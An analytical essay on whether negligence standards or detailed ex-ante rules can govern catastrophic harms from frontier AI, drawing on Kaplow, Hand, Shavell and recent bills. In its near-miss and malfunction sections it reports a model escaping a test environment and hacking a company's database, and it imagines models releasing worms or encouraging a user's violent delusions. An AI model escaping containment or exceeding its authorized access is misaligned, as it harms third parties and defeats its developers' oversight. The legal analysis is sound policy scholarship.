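# Whether case-by-case legal standards can govern rare catastrophic harms from advanced AI

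## Rules, standards and how a standard gets its meaning

Companies that build the most advanced AI models must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. In the United States, the main law bearing on that decision is old and very general. It requires anyone whose activity could foreseeably injure others to take reasonable care to avoid doing so. Suppose a company's tests indicate that a new model could help an untrained person make a known biological weapon. The company has built filters that block most dangerous requests. Three more months of work would make the filters harder to evade, but a competitor is about to release a similar model. Does reasonable care require the company to do that work before release?

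The example is close to the facts. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were nearly able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model could do so. Courts have started to hear the first injury suits over such models, but most concern chatbots and their users, including some who killed themselves. As far as the public record shows, nobody has used a model to carry out a biological attack, and no court has said what reasonable care means for a model that might help cause mass deaths.

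Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about what to do about that gap. Some want detailed rules for the most advanced models before any harm occurs. Others doubt that anyone can write good rules for capabilities nobody has seen, and would let the courts interpret the open duty or have a regulator make it specific.

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Developers first train such a model on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then train it further for particular skills. Older commercial systems each did one job, such as driving a car or diagnosing a disease. A frontier model can write software, assist with laboratory science and carry out long plans on a computer, so it can cause harm in many ways. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung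 (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined one model that writes a computer worm during testing and lets it escape, and another that hacks into bank accounts because a user told it to make money.

Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or very large damage from one incident, though the exact threshold varies by statute. The usual examples are biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Both appear in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

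### Timing and detail

Most dictionaries define "rule" by way of "standard" and "standard" by way of "rule", which has not helped the debate. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, cut through this with a test of timing. A legal command is a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if someone settles the content afterwards, when applying it to particular conduct. "No more than 55 miles per hour" is a rule: once the court knows how fast the car was going, it has little left to decide. "No excessive speed" is a standard. The court must still find out how fast the car was going, and then also decide whether that was too fast for that road on that night. (Technical standards, the specifications that engineering and standards bodies publish, are something else, and many of them work as rules.)

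Rules and standards differ in degree. Where a law falls between them depends on how much people can find out about its requirements before they act, not on its wording alone. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gave the example of a law that forbids releasing "hazardous" substances without listing them. The law is worded as a standard. But if everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study ranking the substances by danger, companies can read the study and plan accordingly, and the law works almost like a rule.

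Rules and standards differ in when their content is settled, and either can be simple or detailed. A rule can set one speed limit for every road or vary the limit with road, vehicle and weather, and a court can apply a standard by looking at one fact or at a hundred. People tend to think of standards as subtler than rules because a judge applying a standard may consider anything. But judges and juries have limited time, as Kaplow pointed out, and nobody commissions a stack of expert studies for an ordinary negligence dispute over modest sums. A tax code, settled in advance, distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if asked what a fair tax was.

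Over- and under-inclusiveness, the common complaint about rules, is mostly a problem with simple rules. A flat speed limit of 55 mph penalizes a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road but not a reckless one doing 50 in fog. A more detailed rule reduces both errors if the lawmaker knows which conditions, such as fog, affect the danger.

Most laws mix rules and standards. In Vermont in the 1940s, a guest passenger in a car could recover damages only by proving "gross or wilful negligence." The legislature had fixed in advance who had to meet this extra requirement, and left courts to decide how bad the driving had to be. California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, had the same structure. It applied to a defined class of "covered" models, and the text that Lawfare quoted imposed a duty of reasonable care against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

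### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. An injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Strict liability, under which a defendant is liable however careful it was, might also apply to them, but courts have been slow to extend it to new activities.

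The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, and Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether leaving it unattended was careless. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

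Suppose an attendant costs $100 a day and, in a crowded harbor, would prevent a $100,000 sinking that otherwise has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each day. The expected loss is $200 a day, so an owner who goes without the attendant is negligent. In a quiet harbor where the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $20 and the owner is not negligent. Only the risk that the precaution would remove counts. Hand thought the tug's crew would have ignored any protest the attendant made about the mooring lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway. But an attendant on board would have noticed the leak and called the tugs, which had pumps, so his absence did cause the sinking.

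If the three-month delay costs the developer $50 million and a man-made epidemic would do $1 trillion in harm, the developer must delay under the formula if doing so lowers the probability of the epidemic by more than 1 in 20,000. One expert witness might estimate the reduction at 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected saving $1 billion, twenty times the cost. Another might estimate it at 1 in 1,000,000, which makes the expected saving $1 million, a fiftieth of the cost. No such epidemic has happened, so a court would have little evidence with which to correct either estimate.

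A larger loss makes the formula harder to apply. If the harm is $100 trillion, the threshold drops to 1 in 2 million, and the outcome depends on differences between probabilities that nobody can measure. The formula would forbid almost any release if a court set the loss high enough, and would require no precautions if the court dismissed the probability as speculation. Even B is uncertain, because delaying a model also delays its benefits, some of which go to people who have no dealings with the developer.

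Hand himself came to doubt the arithmetic. His opinion in *Moisan v. Loftus et al* (Hand, 1949), two years after the barge case, concerned a truck that skidded on ice. He wrote that the size of possible injuries cannot be estimated even approximately, and that statistics on probability "never are" available. He called attempts to quantify "illusory", useful at most for directing attention to the factor that mattered in a given case.

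It is also unclear how much courts use the formula. The tort scholar Richard Wright counted only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned it, and argues that Hand never used it to resolve a case and that courts usually look instead to the rights and relationships of the parties. Juries can reject a cost-benefit argument even when the numbers support it. Ford argued in the 1970s that a safety feature for its Pinto, at $11 a car, would have cost $137 million in total and prevented $49.5 million in harm, but the jury still found Ford negligent. In a later suit over cigarette lighters without child-proofing, the plaintiff put the cost at $50 million and the avoidable losses at $200–270 million, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could infer negligence. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article that discusses both cases, explains the difference by what each individual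 stood to lose, since child-proofing would have cost the buyer of a lighter a few cents and the victim lost a life without it.

Who is right about this makes little difference to a frontier developer, because a judge who thinks in terms of rights must still consider how likely the harm was and what could have been done about it. Fires started by lighters happen often enough to count, which makes their likelihood easier to estimate.

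### From a dispute to a precedent

When the formula does not make clear what reasonable care requires, people can often learn it from decided cases. Somebody who suffers a loss sues whoever they blame, and a court decides the case. If the judge publishes a written opinion explaining the decision, lawyers can read it, and people in a similar position can learn what the court expected of the defendant. A jury verdict alone provides much less guidance because juries do not give reasons.

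The barge case is a good example because its holding is so narrow. Hand decided that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away, and added that "it is all that we do hold". He expressly left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. After 1947, then, an owner who left a barge empty at noon in a busy harbor could roughly predict whether a court would find him negligent, but if he left it empty at midnight, both he and whoever sued him had to argue by analogy.

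*Moisan* contains such an argument. The injured passenger relied on an earlier Vermont case in which a driver came off a bridge at night at 50 miles per hour, missed the ruts he knew he had to follow, and ran into loose sand beside a steep drop. Hand thought this quite different from driving at a similar speed onto what looked like a patch of water, because the first driver knew the danger and had a warning flare in front of him, while the second made the sort of mistake most drivers make. Hand also compared the skid with another precedent. He conceded that the probabilities might not have been far apart, and could say only that the difference seemed enough to put the cases "in separate classes". Each comparison places another case on one side of the line or the other, and with enough cases people can see roughly where the line runs.

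Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partially. A first ruling on frontier AI would probably convert very little. If a court held that a developer was careless because it released a model without any test for biological misuse, the next developer would know that it had to test, but not which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

Besides precedent, courts consider expert testimony and what others in the trade do. Hand, for example, accepted that harbor custom might determine whether an attendant was needed at night. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards or best practice as strong evidence of negligence. Breach of a statute meant to prevent the harm that occurred can be conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance protects a defendant less, because a company can follow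 every regulation and still be negligent, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

Suits over stolen personal data draw on these materials. The duty is again only reasonable care, but the policy group Fathom notes that plaintiffs commonly point to specific omissions, such as missing firewalls, weak encryption or a known vulnerability the company ignored. Security engineers had discussed such failures extensively before any judge did.

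Several frontier developers also test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks. A court could compare a developer's conduct with its competitors' practice or with its own promises. But the people who set the custom are largely the people whose conduct is in question, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the leading experts have close ties to the same few companies.

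### What can bring a case

Something must trigger a case before anyone can decide it. For frontier AI, the four possible triggers are a harm, a near miss, a breach that causes no harm, and an application for approval.

Negligence cases usually begin after harm has occurred. The escaped worm destroys property, the owners sue, and a court examines, perhaps many years later, what the developer did. Fathom invites sympathy for the juror who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field had barely formed.

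A near miss is harder to bring before a court, because negligence law compensates people only for injuries they have suffered. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database, an incident that Ramakrishnan cites as evidence of growing risk. The hacked company could consider suing over its losses, but no one can sue over the harm the same model might have done to a hospital network. An agency with the power to investigate could still examine the containment measures and say whether they were good enough.

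The law can act on a breach that has hurt nobody only if it imposes a duty that somebody can enforce before harm occurs. If a statute requires developers to test for certain dangers, a regulator can fine a company that skipped the tests even if its model proves harmless. The duty might be a precise rule or an open standard such as "adequate testing". If it is a standard, the regulator's decision helps define "adequate".

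An application for approval comes earliest. Under a licensing regime, a developer must ask permission before it trains or releases a model, and the regulator decides whether that particular model, with its safeguards, is safe enough. This is case-by-case adjudication, just as a lawsuit is. The legal test may be as open as "reasonable care", but the decision comes before the release, and so before any harm the release could cause. Kaplow observed that where a decision concerns future conduct, as with licences and injunctions, it may hardly matter whether the law is settled beforehand or afterwards, since either way the answer comes before the conduct.

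"Case by case" and "after harm" are therefore separate ideas, although writers on AI liability often treat them as one. The objection that precedent will come too late is strongest against a system that waits for injured people to sue. It is much weaker against licensing, where the worry is whether the regulator can judge a model it has only just seen. Licensing decisions can also build up precedent if the agency publishes its reasons, because the second applicant can then read why the first succeeded or failed instead of having to guess from a one-line decision.

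## The case for detailed rules when precedent may never arrive

The argument for detailed rules starts from the worry that courts will decide the cases that would tell frontier developers what reasonable care requires too late, or never. It has five steps:

1. An open standard gives people little guidance until somebody has decided cases under it.
2. Courts decide those cases only after harm has occurred.
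3. Catastrophic harms from AI are rare, so there will be few cases.
4. The first catastrophe may be too large for anyone to treat it as a lesson.
5. Lawmakers should therefore settle the content of the duty beforehand, in detailed rules.

### Care under an uncertain standard

Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either more or less careful. A developer that cannot tell what a court will demand can take extra precautions, but it will not necessarily do so.

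Suppose a developer is deciding how long to test a model, and each month of testing costs 10. The expected harm is 200 with no testing, 120 after one month, 80 after two, 65 after three and 60 after four. Three months is the right amount, because the third month prevents 15 of expected harm, while a fourth would prevent only 5. A developer that knew courts required three months would test for three and owe no damages.

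Now suppose courts are equally likely to require two, three or four months. A developer that stops at three has a 1 in 3 chance of losing the case, so its expected damages are about 22. It can avoid that risk by spending 10 on a fourth month, so it tests for longer than it should. Suppose instead that half of all juries would excuse a developer that had done no testing, and the other half would hold one liable even if it had tested for a year. The developer then expects to pay for half of whatever harm it causes, whether it tests for a week or for six months. The third month saves it 7.5 in expected damages and costs 10, so it stops at two.

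Catastrophic risk from frontier AI looks more like the case where juries disagree. Expert witnesses can differ a thousandfold over the probability of a man-made epidemic, so one jury may think a precaution obviously necessary while another thinks it a waste of money. An open standard therefore probably produces too little care, although a developer that worries about its reputation may take more care than its lawyers advise.

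A precise rule removes the guesswork, but developers will follow it even if the number it sets is wrong. If a statute required two months of testing, developers would test for two months, whether or not that was long enough.

### Why the cases may not come

Negligence suits follow injuries, and even then a precedent can take a long time. Kaplow noted that the parties may litigate for years, and that many settle, which leaves no opinion for others to read. Union Carbide, for instance, settled over the Bhopal gas leak. Kaplow added that if a court does rule, the loser may appeal, and the final decision may be so narrow that it resolves little beyond its own facts. For example, the *Anna C* sank in January 1944, and Hand's opinion, issued in 1947, addressed barge owners' duties only during the working hours of daylight.

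Three years mattered little to barge owners because barges changed little between 1944 and 1947. Frontier models change faster. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that performance on one coding benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level in a single year. A ruling three years after a model's release would probably concern a model the developer no longer offered and tests its engineers no longer used.

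Precedent takes much longer to develop when the harm is rare. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% a year, a risk few people would accept, there would be about an 82% chance of ten years passing without one. Courts would also need to decide more than one case to build a line of precedent.

Smaller accidents may supply some of the missing precedent. If the company that an OpenAI model hacked in July 2026 sued and won, the court would have to explain what was wrong with the containment, and other developers could learn from its opinion. But most suits so far are about chatbots, and a ruling on what a developer owes a suicidal user will not help much in deciding which biological tests a developer should run before release.

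The claim about size is the most dramatic, and its force depends on how large the harm is. A legal system that relies on precedent accepts the first loss and learns from it how to avoid the next. That is tolerable when the loss is a barge, but much less so when it is an epidemic that does $1 trillion in harm, and in the most extreme scenarios no court would be left to hear the case. But many events that count as catastrophes are far smaller. A cyberattack that did $1 billion in damage would leave courts, legislators and most developers in place, and all of them would learn from it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban the most powerful systems altogether, has compared the danger to Chernobyl and to a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Governments did learn from Chernobyl. The reason to act earlier in such cases is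 that the harm is too great to accept for the sake of learning from it, which is a weaker claim than that nobody will be around to learn.

### Whether the threat of damages is enough

The lack of precedent would matter less if the prospect of an enormous judgment made developers careful anyway. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether a society should rely on the threat of lawsuits or regulate in advance: whether companies or regulators know more about the danger, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

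Two of the four factors favor liability for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, though a government may know more about pathogens and who is trying to obtain them. Liability also usually costs less to run, since courts spend money only when somebody brings a case, while a regulator spends it every year.

The other two factors favor regulation. The victims of an epidemic might never find out who to sue, because they would have to trace the pathogen to a laboratory, the laboratory to a user, and the user to one model among several. No developer could pay for the worst outcomes. Shavell thought it was often best to use liability and regulation together. Of his four factors, only the inability to pay necessarily gets worse as the possible harm grows, so the argument about catastrophes depends heavily on it.

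*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) works out what happens when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes. For example, a firm worth 100 might sell a product that has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 10,000. A precaution that cut the chance to 1% would prevent 100 of expected harm a year, so it would be worth taking at any cost below 100. But the firm cannot lose more than the 100 it has. Under strict liability, where it pays whether or not it was careless, the precaution saves it only 1 (1% of 100). If the precaution costs 2, the firm will not take it.

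Negligence does a little better, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Taking the precaution removes the firm's entire expected liability, which is 2% of 100, so the firm will spend up to 2 on it. It will still refuse any precaution that costs between 2 and 100. If the precaution costs 50, the firm would have to be worth 2,500 for the threat of a negligence suit to give it enough reason to act. That is a quarter of the possible loss, so the threat can work even on a firm that couldn't pay for all the harm, but this firm is worth only 100.

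This describes some frontier AI developers better than others. Google could pay for a billion-dollar accident, so it has good reason to prevent one. A startup that adapts another company's model could not, and it has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay. In the trillion-dollar epidemic, most developers would be in roughly the same position as the firm worth 100.

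Liability can also discourage a company from finding out what its models can do. If a developer tests for a dangerous capability and finds it, the test creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain. The developer must then either pay for safeguards or release the model despite knowing the danger. Without the test, it can say that nobody foresaw the harm. A court could treat the failure to test as careless, but the injured person would still have to show what the test would have found.

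Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks, and doubts that judges or legislators can solve it by adjusting the liability rules. Ramakrishnan calls after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". This judgment carries more weight because Ramakrishnan otherwise defends negligence as the best available form of liability.

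Ramakrishnan also considers the danger that a company close to insolvency will gamble. Suppose a developer had assets of 100 and has lost 95 to judgments over earlier accidents. A rushed release could earn it 200. If the release goes badly, its owners lose only their last 5, however much harm it does to everyone else. Damages therefore deter a company least when it has the most reason to take risks. An order forbidding the release would still bind the company, and the prospect of prison would still deter its executives, because neither depends on how much money the company has left.

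### What the rules would say

Detailed rules for frontier models could prescribe tests, set capability limits that block a release, or ban some systems outright. A prescribed test might have novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without. A capability limit might block the model's release if the novices who used it succeeded more than twice as often as the others, until the developer's safeguards had brought that ratio down. A ban would apply no matter how good the safeguards were.

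Members of Congress have introduced bills that move in this direction. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for a "rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment." This means a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model's deployment in the most serious cases, where the developer has broken clear requirements or the model poses substantial risks to public safety. ARI also wants mandatory testing before release and adequate safeguards against any dangerous capabilities found. Developers could contribute expertise, but the government would make the final decision on what the law requires. Companies that followed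 the federal requirements could still be sued.

ARI accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It also objects that the government already controls releases without a settled procedure. The Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

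Both complaints are good reasons for binding requirements and a predictable process, but less obviously for detailed rules. ARI's own conditions leave a lot to the regulator's judgment, since a regulator that had to decide whether a risk was "substantial" or a safeguard "adequate" would be applying a standard.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

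The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first definition instead covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include a model that was only as good as people are.

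The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it to the public. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

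The most contested part is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
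- modify the system's own functions.

One is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of them, even for use inside the company.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, whose September press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in the research. Reason concedes that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating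 research, but applying the word "automate" requires no such judgment. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that misread the list could not rely on good intentions as a defense.

The sponsors came closest to a reply at the bill's launch, two months before Reason's article. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. That fits the pause, which has a computing threshold, but it does not answer the objection about the list, since a system needs only one of the traits to fall under the ban. Sanders argued at the launch that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them make their products more advanced would be irresponsible. Someone who accepts that may be content for the ban to cover today's most capable models. In November,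 Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A bill limited to that would avoid some of the trouble with the longer list, but it would need to define the term, which according to Reason the present text uses once without defining.

The bill is meant to settle matters in advance, but only parts of it work as rules. The computing threshold does, because a developer can count the operations before it starts training. The phrase "greatly accelerate" does not, and neither does "deceive humans", at least until someone decides whether a chatbot that bluffs in a card game has deceived its opponent. Because the penalty is prison, companies would have good reason to want such questions settled early.

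### From early duties to detailed rules

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If precedent comes late or never, and the threat of damages is too small to replace it, then somebody needs the power to act before harm occurs. But an agency that licenses models or fines developers for inadequate testing can do that under an open standard, so the argument doesn't show that lawmakers must write the tests and limits into detailed rules.

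Ramakrishnan's proposal would empower government institutions or neutral outside experts to ensure that developers properly investigate and mitigate their risks. This would address the worry that some companies prefer not to know about their risks, if the experts could require tests that the developer had skipped. But "properly" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable". Even the Sanders and Casar bill would leave many of the hard decisions to a department that reviews applications.

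The case for early duties supports detailed rules only if lawmakers can already identify the right tests and limits, and these will still be right for the next model. The rarity and size of catastrophes give no reason to believe this. Shavell's point about knowledge is a reason to doubt it, since the people who know most about the models work for the developers.

Detailed rules still have one advantage over an open standard, which leaves a developer guessing what the regulator will accept. Craswell and Calfee's analysis applies to that guess as much as to a guess about a jury. But the agency could start to reduce the uncertainty with its first published decision, which would need only an application.

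## The case for open standards when capabilities are new

Lawmakers can write rules only about dangers they have thought of. A duty of reasonable care applies to a new danger as soon as it appears, even if no lawmaker foresaw it. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court applied the ordinary duty of care to anthrax, holding that whoever keeps it must take reasonable care to stop other people from stealing it and killing someone with it. Ramakrishnan cites the decision in arguing that an AI developer would owe a similar duty to guard a dangerous model against theft.

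The usual reply is that a duty can cover a danger without giving much guidance about it. A laboratory that stores anthrax knows roughly what precautions to take, but a developer whose model can do something no earlier model could may have no idea which tests or safeguards would satisfy a court. Supporters of open standards answer that the developer is still better placed than a legislature to work this out. A developer can satisfy a rule that lists five tests by running only those five, whereas an open duty also requires it to deal with any further danger it finds. This works only if the developer looks for further dangers, and the fear of lawsuits gives it some reason not to.

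### Negligence and product liability

Ramakrishnan calls frontier models "polymathic and protean", meaning they serve many purposes and keep changing. He defends negligence because the other branches of injury law developed around particular kinds of business and fit these models badly. The most promising alternative is product liability, which makes sellers and distributors pay when defective goods injure people. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in the first major injury suit of its kind. But product liability applies only when someone has sold or distributed a product, normally for commercial reasons.

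Several of the worst scenarios involve no sale. An employee might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them to kill people. A foreign government might intercept the weights on their way to a classified test. OpenAI staff, with armed guards, have already carried one model's weights into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases. A developer might publish a model's weights for anyone to download, without seeking profit. In all these cases, product liability probably or certainly does not apply, but negligence law still requires reasonable care.

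The same is true when a developer uses a model only inside the company. Ramakrishnan imagines an unreleased model that works as a sales agent on message boards and encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother until the man attacks him. The brother has no product claim because nobody bought the model, but he can argue that the developer was careless. Internal use matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a developer may keep its most capable model in-house for months before releasing it.

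Courts could extend product liability to fill these gaps, but they would also be extending its rule that everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable for a defective product. A hobbyist who downloaded a free model and built a small application on it could then owe damages for a flaw that only the original developer could have found.

Strict liability would cover every case, but Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would pay for all the harm from misuse but receive only part of the model's benefit, so it might withhold abilities that do more good than harm. A court applying negligence can take those wider benefits into account.

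Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted what a new model would do, though one might expect that defense in a negligence suit. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions. A company that admitted it had released a model it could not control would be inviting the jury to award punitive damages.

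Negligence protects people's bodies and property well, but it covers purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a model repeatedly broke into a company's database without damaging anything, existing tort law would give the company nothing, even if it spent a large sum investigating. He wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. So reasonable care doesn't cover every new danger from the first day, but it does cover the deaths and physical destruction that make up most catastrophic harm.

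### The malfunction doctrine

Plaintiffs have difficulty proving what a developer did wrong when the developer has most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make this easier. If the plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury may conclude from that alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

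The idea extends one from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a man walking below. Barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the man did not have to show exactly what had gone wrong.

Courts would need a test for what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several: the model did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it, it violated clear public expectations of safety, or it acted against the developer's own specific intentions. If a model escaped from a test environment and deleted a hospital's patient records, the hospital would prove the break-in and the deletion. Both would plainly be criminal if a person had done them, so the case could go to a jury without an expert on containment.

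More injured people would probably sue under this doctrine, and they could get larger settlements. But the doctrine would do less to clarify what reasonable care requires, because neither the plaintiff nor the jury would have to identify the missing precaution. The next developer would learn that its model must not delete hospital records, which it presumably already knew, but might not learn how to prevent it. The doctrine also fits malfunction better than misuse. If a terrorist poses as a vaccine researcher and a model gives accurate laboratory advice, it is not obvious that the model has malfunctioned.

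Even with these changes to negligence, Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required". In September 2024 he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that prescriptive regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but in 2026 he wrote that they were now emerging. He would keep negligence as a backstop, since the industry might capture a regulator or know far more than its staff.

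### General law and new machines

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2026) goes further than Ramakrishnan, arguing that general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, can handle most new technology without new statutes. Dickinson argues that legislatures tend to panic about inventions and then pass detailed laws that become outdated and protect established companies from competition.

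His best example is the elevator. By 1905 American courts had decided enough elevator cases to fill the second edition of a legal treatise. They required owners to use sound materials and workmanship and to exercise due diligence in keeping elevators reasonably safe. Legislatures added specific rules. Many states made it illegal for anyone under 18 to operate an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over 2 miles per hour. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 in the morning. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These laws look absurd now, but a lawyer today would still recognize the duty the courts applied.

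Dickinson makes a similar point about chatbots. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been to prison for bribery. No earlier court had needed to consider defamation by a language model, but liability depends on fault and publication, and a company can be at fault for what its machine publishes. A judge can therefore apply existing defamation law to chatbots.

Another of Dickinson's examples supports his argument less well. In the 1980s, Congress passed a law against computer hacking that punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. As computers spread to every office, employees who checked personal email at work risked breaking the law. Dickinson attributes the problem to writing a statute for one period's technology, but the phrase was vague rather than too detailed. Federal appeals courts disagreed about it for decades before the Supreme Court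 narrowed it in 2021, by six votes to three. Case-by-case interpretation took that long even though people used computers at work every day and lawsuits were plentiful.

Dickinson wants the law to respond "after the harm, not before the idea." That is reasonable for elevators, since a single accident kills only a few people. His history also covers printing presses, novels, comic books and video games, none of which could kill thousands of people in one incident. His evidence that lawmakers imagine catastrophes that don't happen therefore comes largely from technologies that were unlikely to cause one.

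### Whether anyone can write the technical standards

A more practical objection to detailed rules is that nobody yet knows what to put in them. In *Science, Standards, Laws*, an essay from about the end of February 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball compared AI models with car brakes. Under the federal standard he quoted, a light vehicle must be able to make five stops from 60 miles per hour, each at a deceleration of at least 15 feet per second per second, and then five more. When a car's brakes fail, a court can ask whether they met such requirements. Ball thought nobody could write a comparable standard for AI, because researchers did not know enough about how models work, how people would use them or how they fail.

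He accepted detailed requirements in principle, but he wanted research to come first, then technical standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and only then laws requiring developers to follow those standards. He feared that without technical standards, the law would hold developers responsible for any misuse of their models, even when they had done nothing wrong.

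This fear is as much a problem for open standards as for rules. Ball wrote that it would take significant breakthroughs to specify "what constitutes a reasonable standard of care in AI model development." If the best engineers cannot describe a reasonably safe model, jurors will struggle too. The only advantage of an open standard is that a wrong answer binds one defendant in one case, while a wrong rule binds the whole industry until somebody changes it.

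Ball has since supported at least some duties that apply before harm occurs. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ramakrishnan wrote that a chief task of frontier AI regulation was to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They suggested that, at a minimum, developers might have to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities and report when a particularly dangerous capability had plausibly emerged. Lawmakers can require these disclosures without knowing what a safe model looks like, so the argument from ignorance is much stronger against rules about safeguards than against rules about disclosure.

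The capabilities of new models are still poorly understood. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its newest model did so well on many of the company's most concrete tests that they could no longer measure its abilities. The company had to rely more on trends and on its staff's impressions. A statute that prescribed those tests would already have needed new ones.

### Evasion and patching

Even critics of detailed rules usually concede that they give people certainty. Dickinson, for example, notes that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on unreasonable speed. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that rules give more certainty than principles (broad commands of the kind called standards here) when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. But he thought principles can give more certainty when the conduct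 is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. Companies with a lot to gain look for ways around a detailed rule, lawmakers patch it, and the companies look for ways around the patch. Tax is the familiar example. According to Black (2008), lawyers had been debating for some time whether tax law should rely more on principles, and Braithwaite had joined in.

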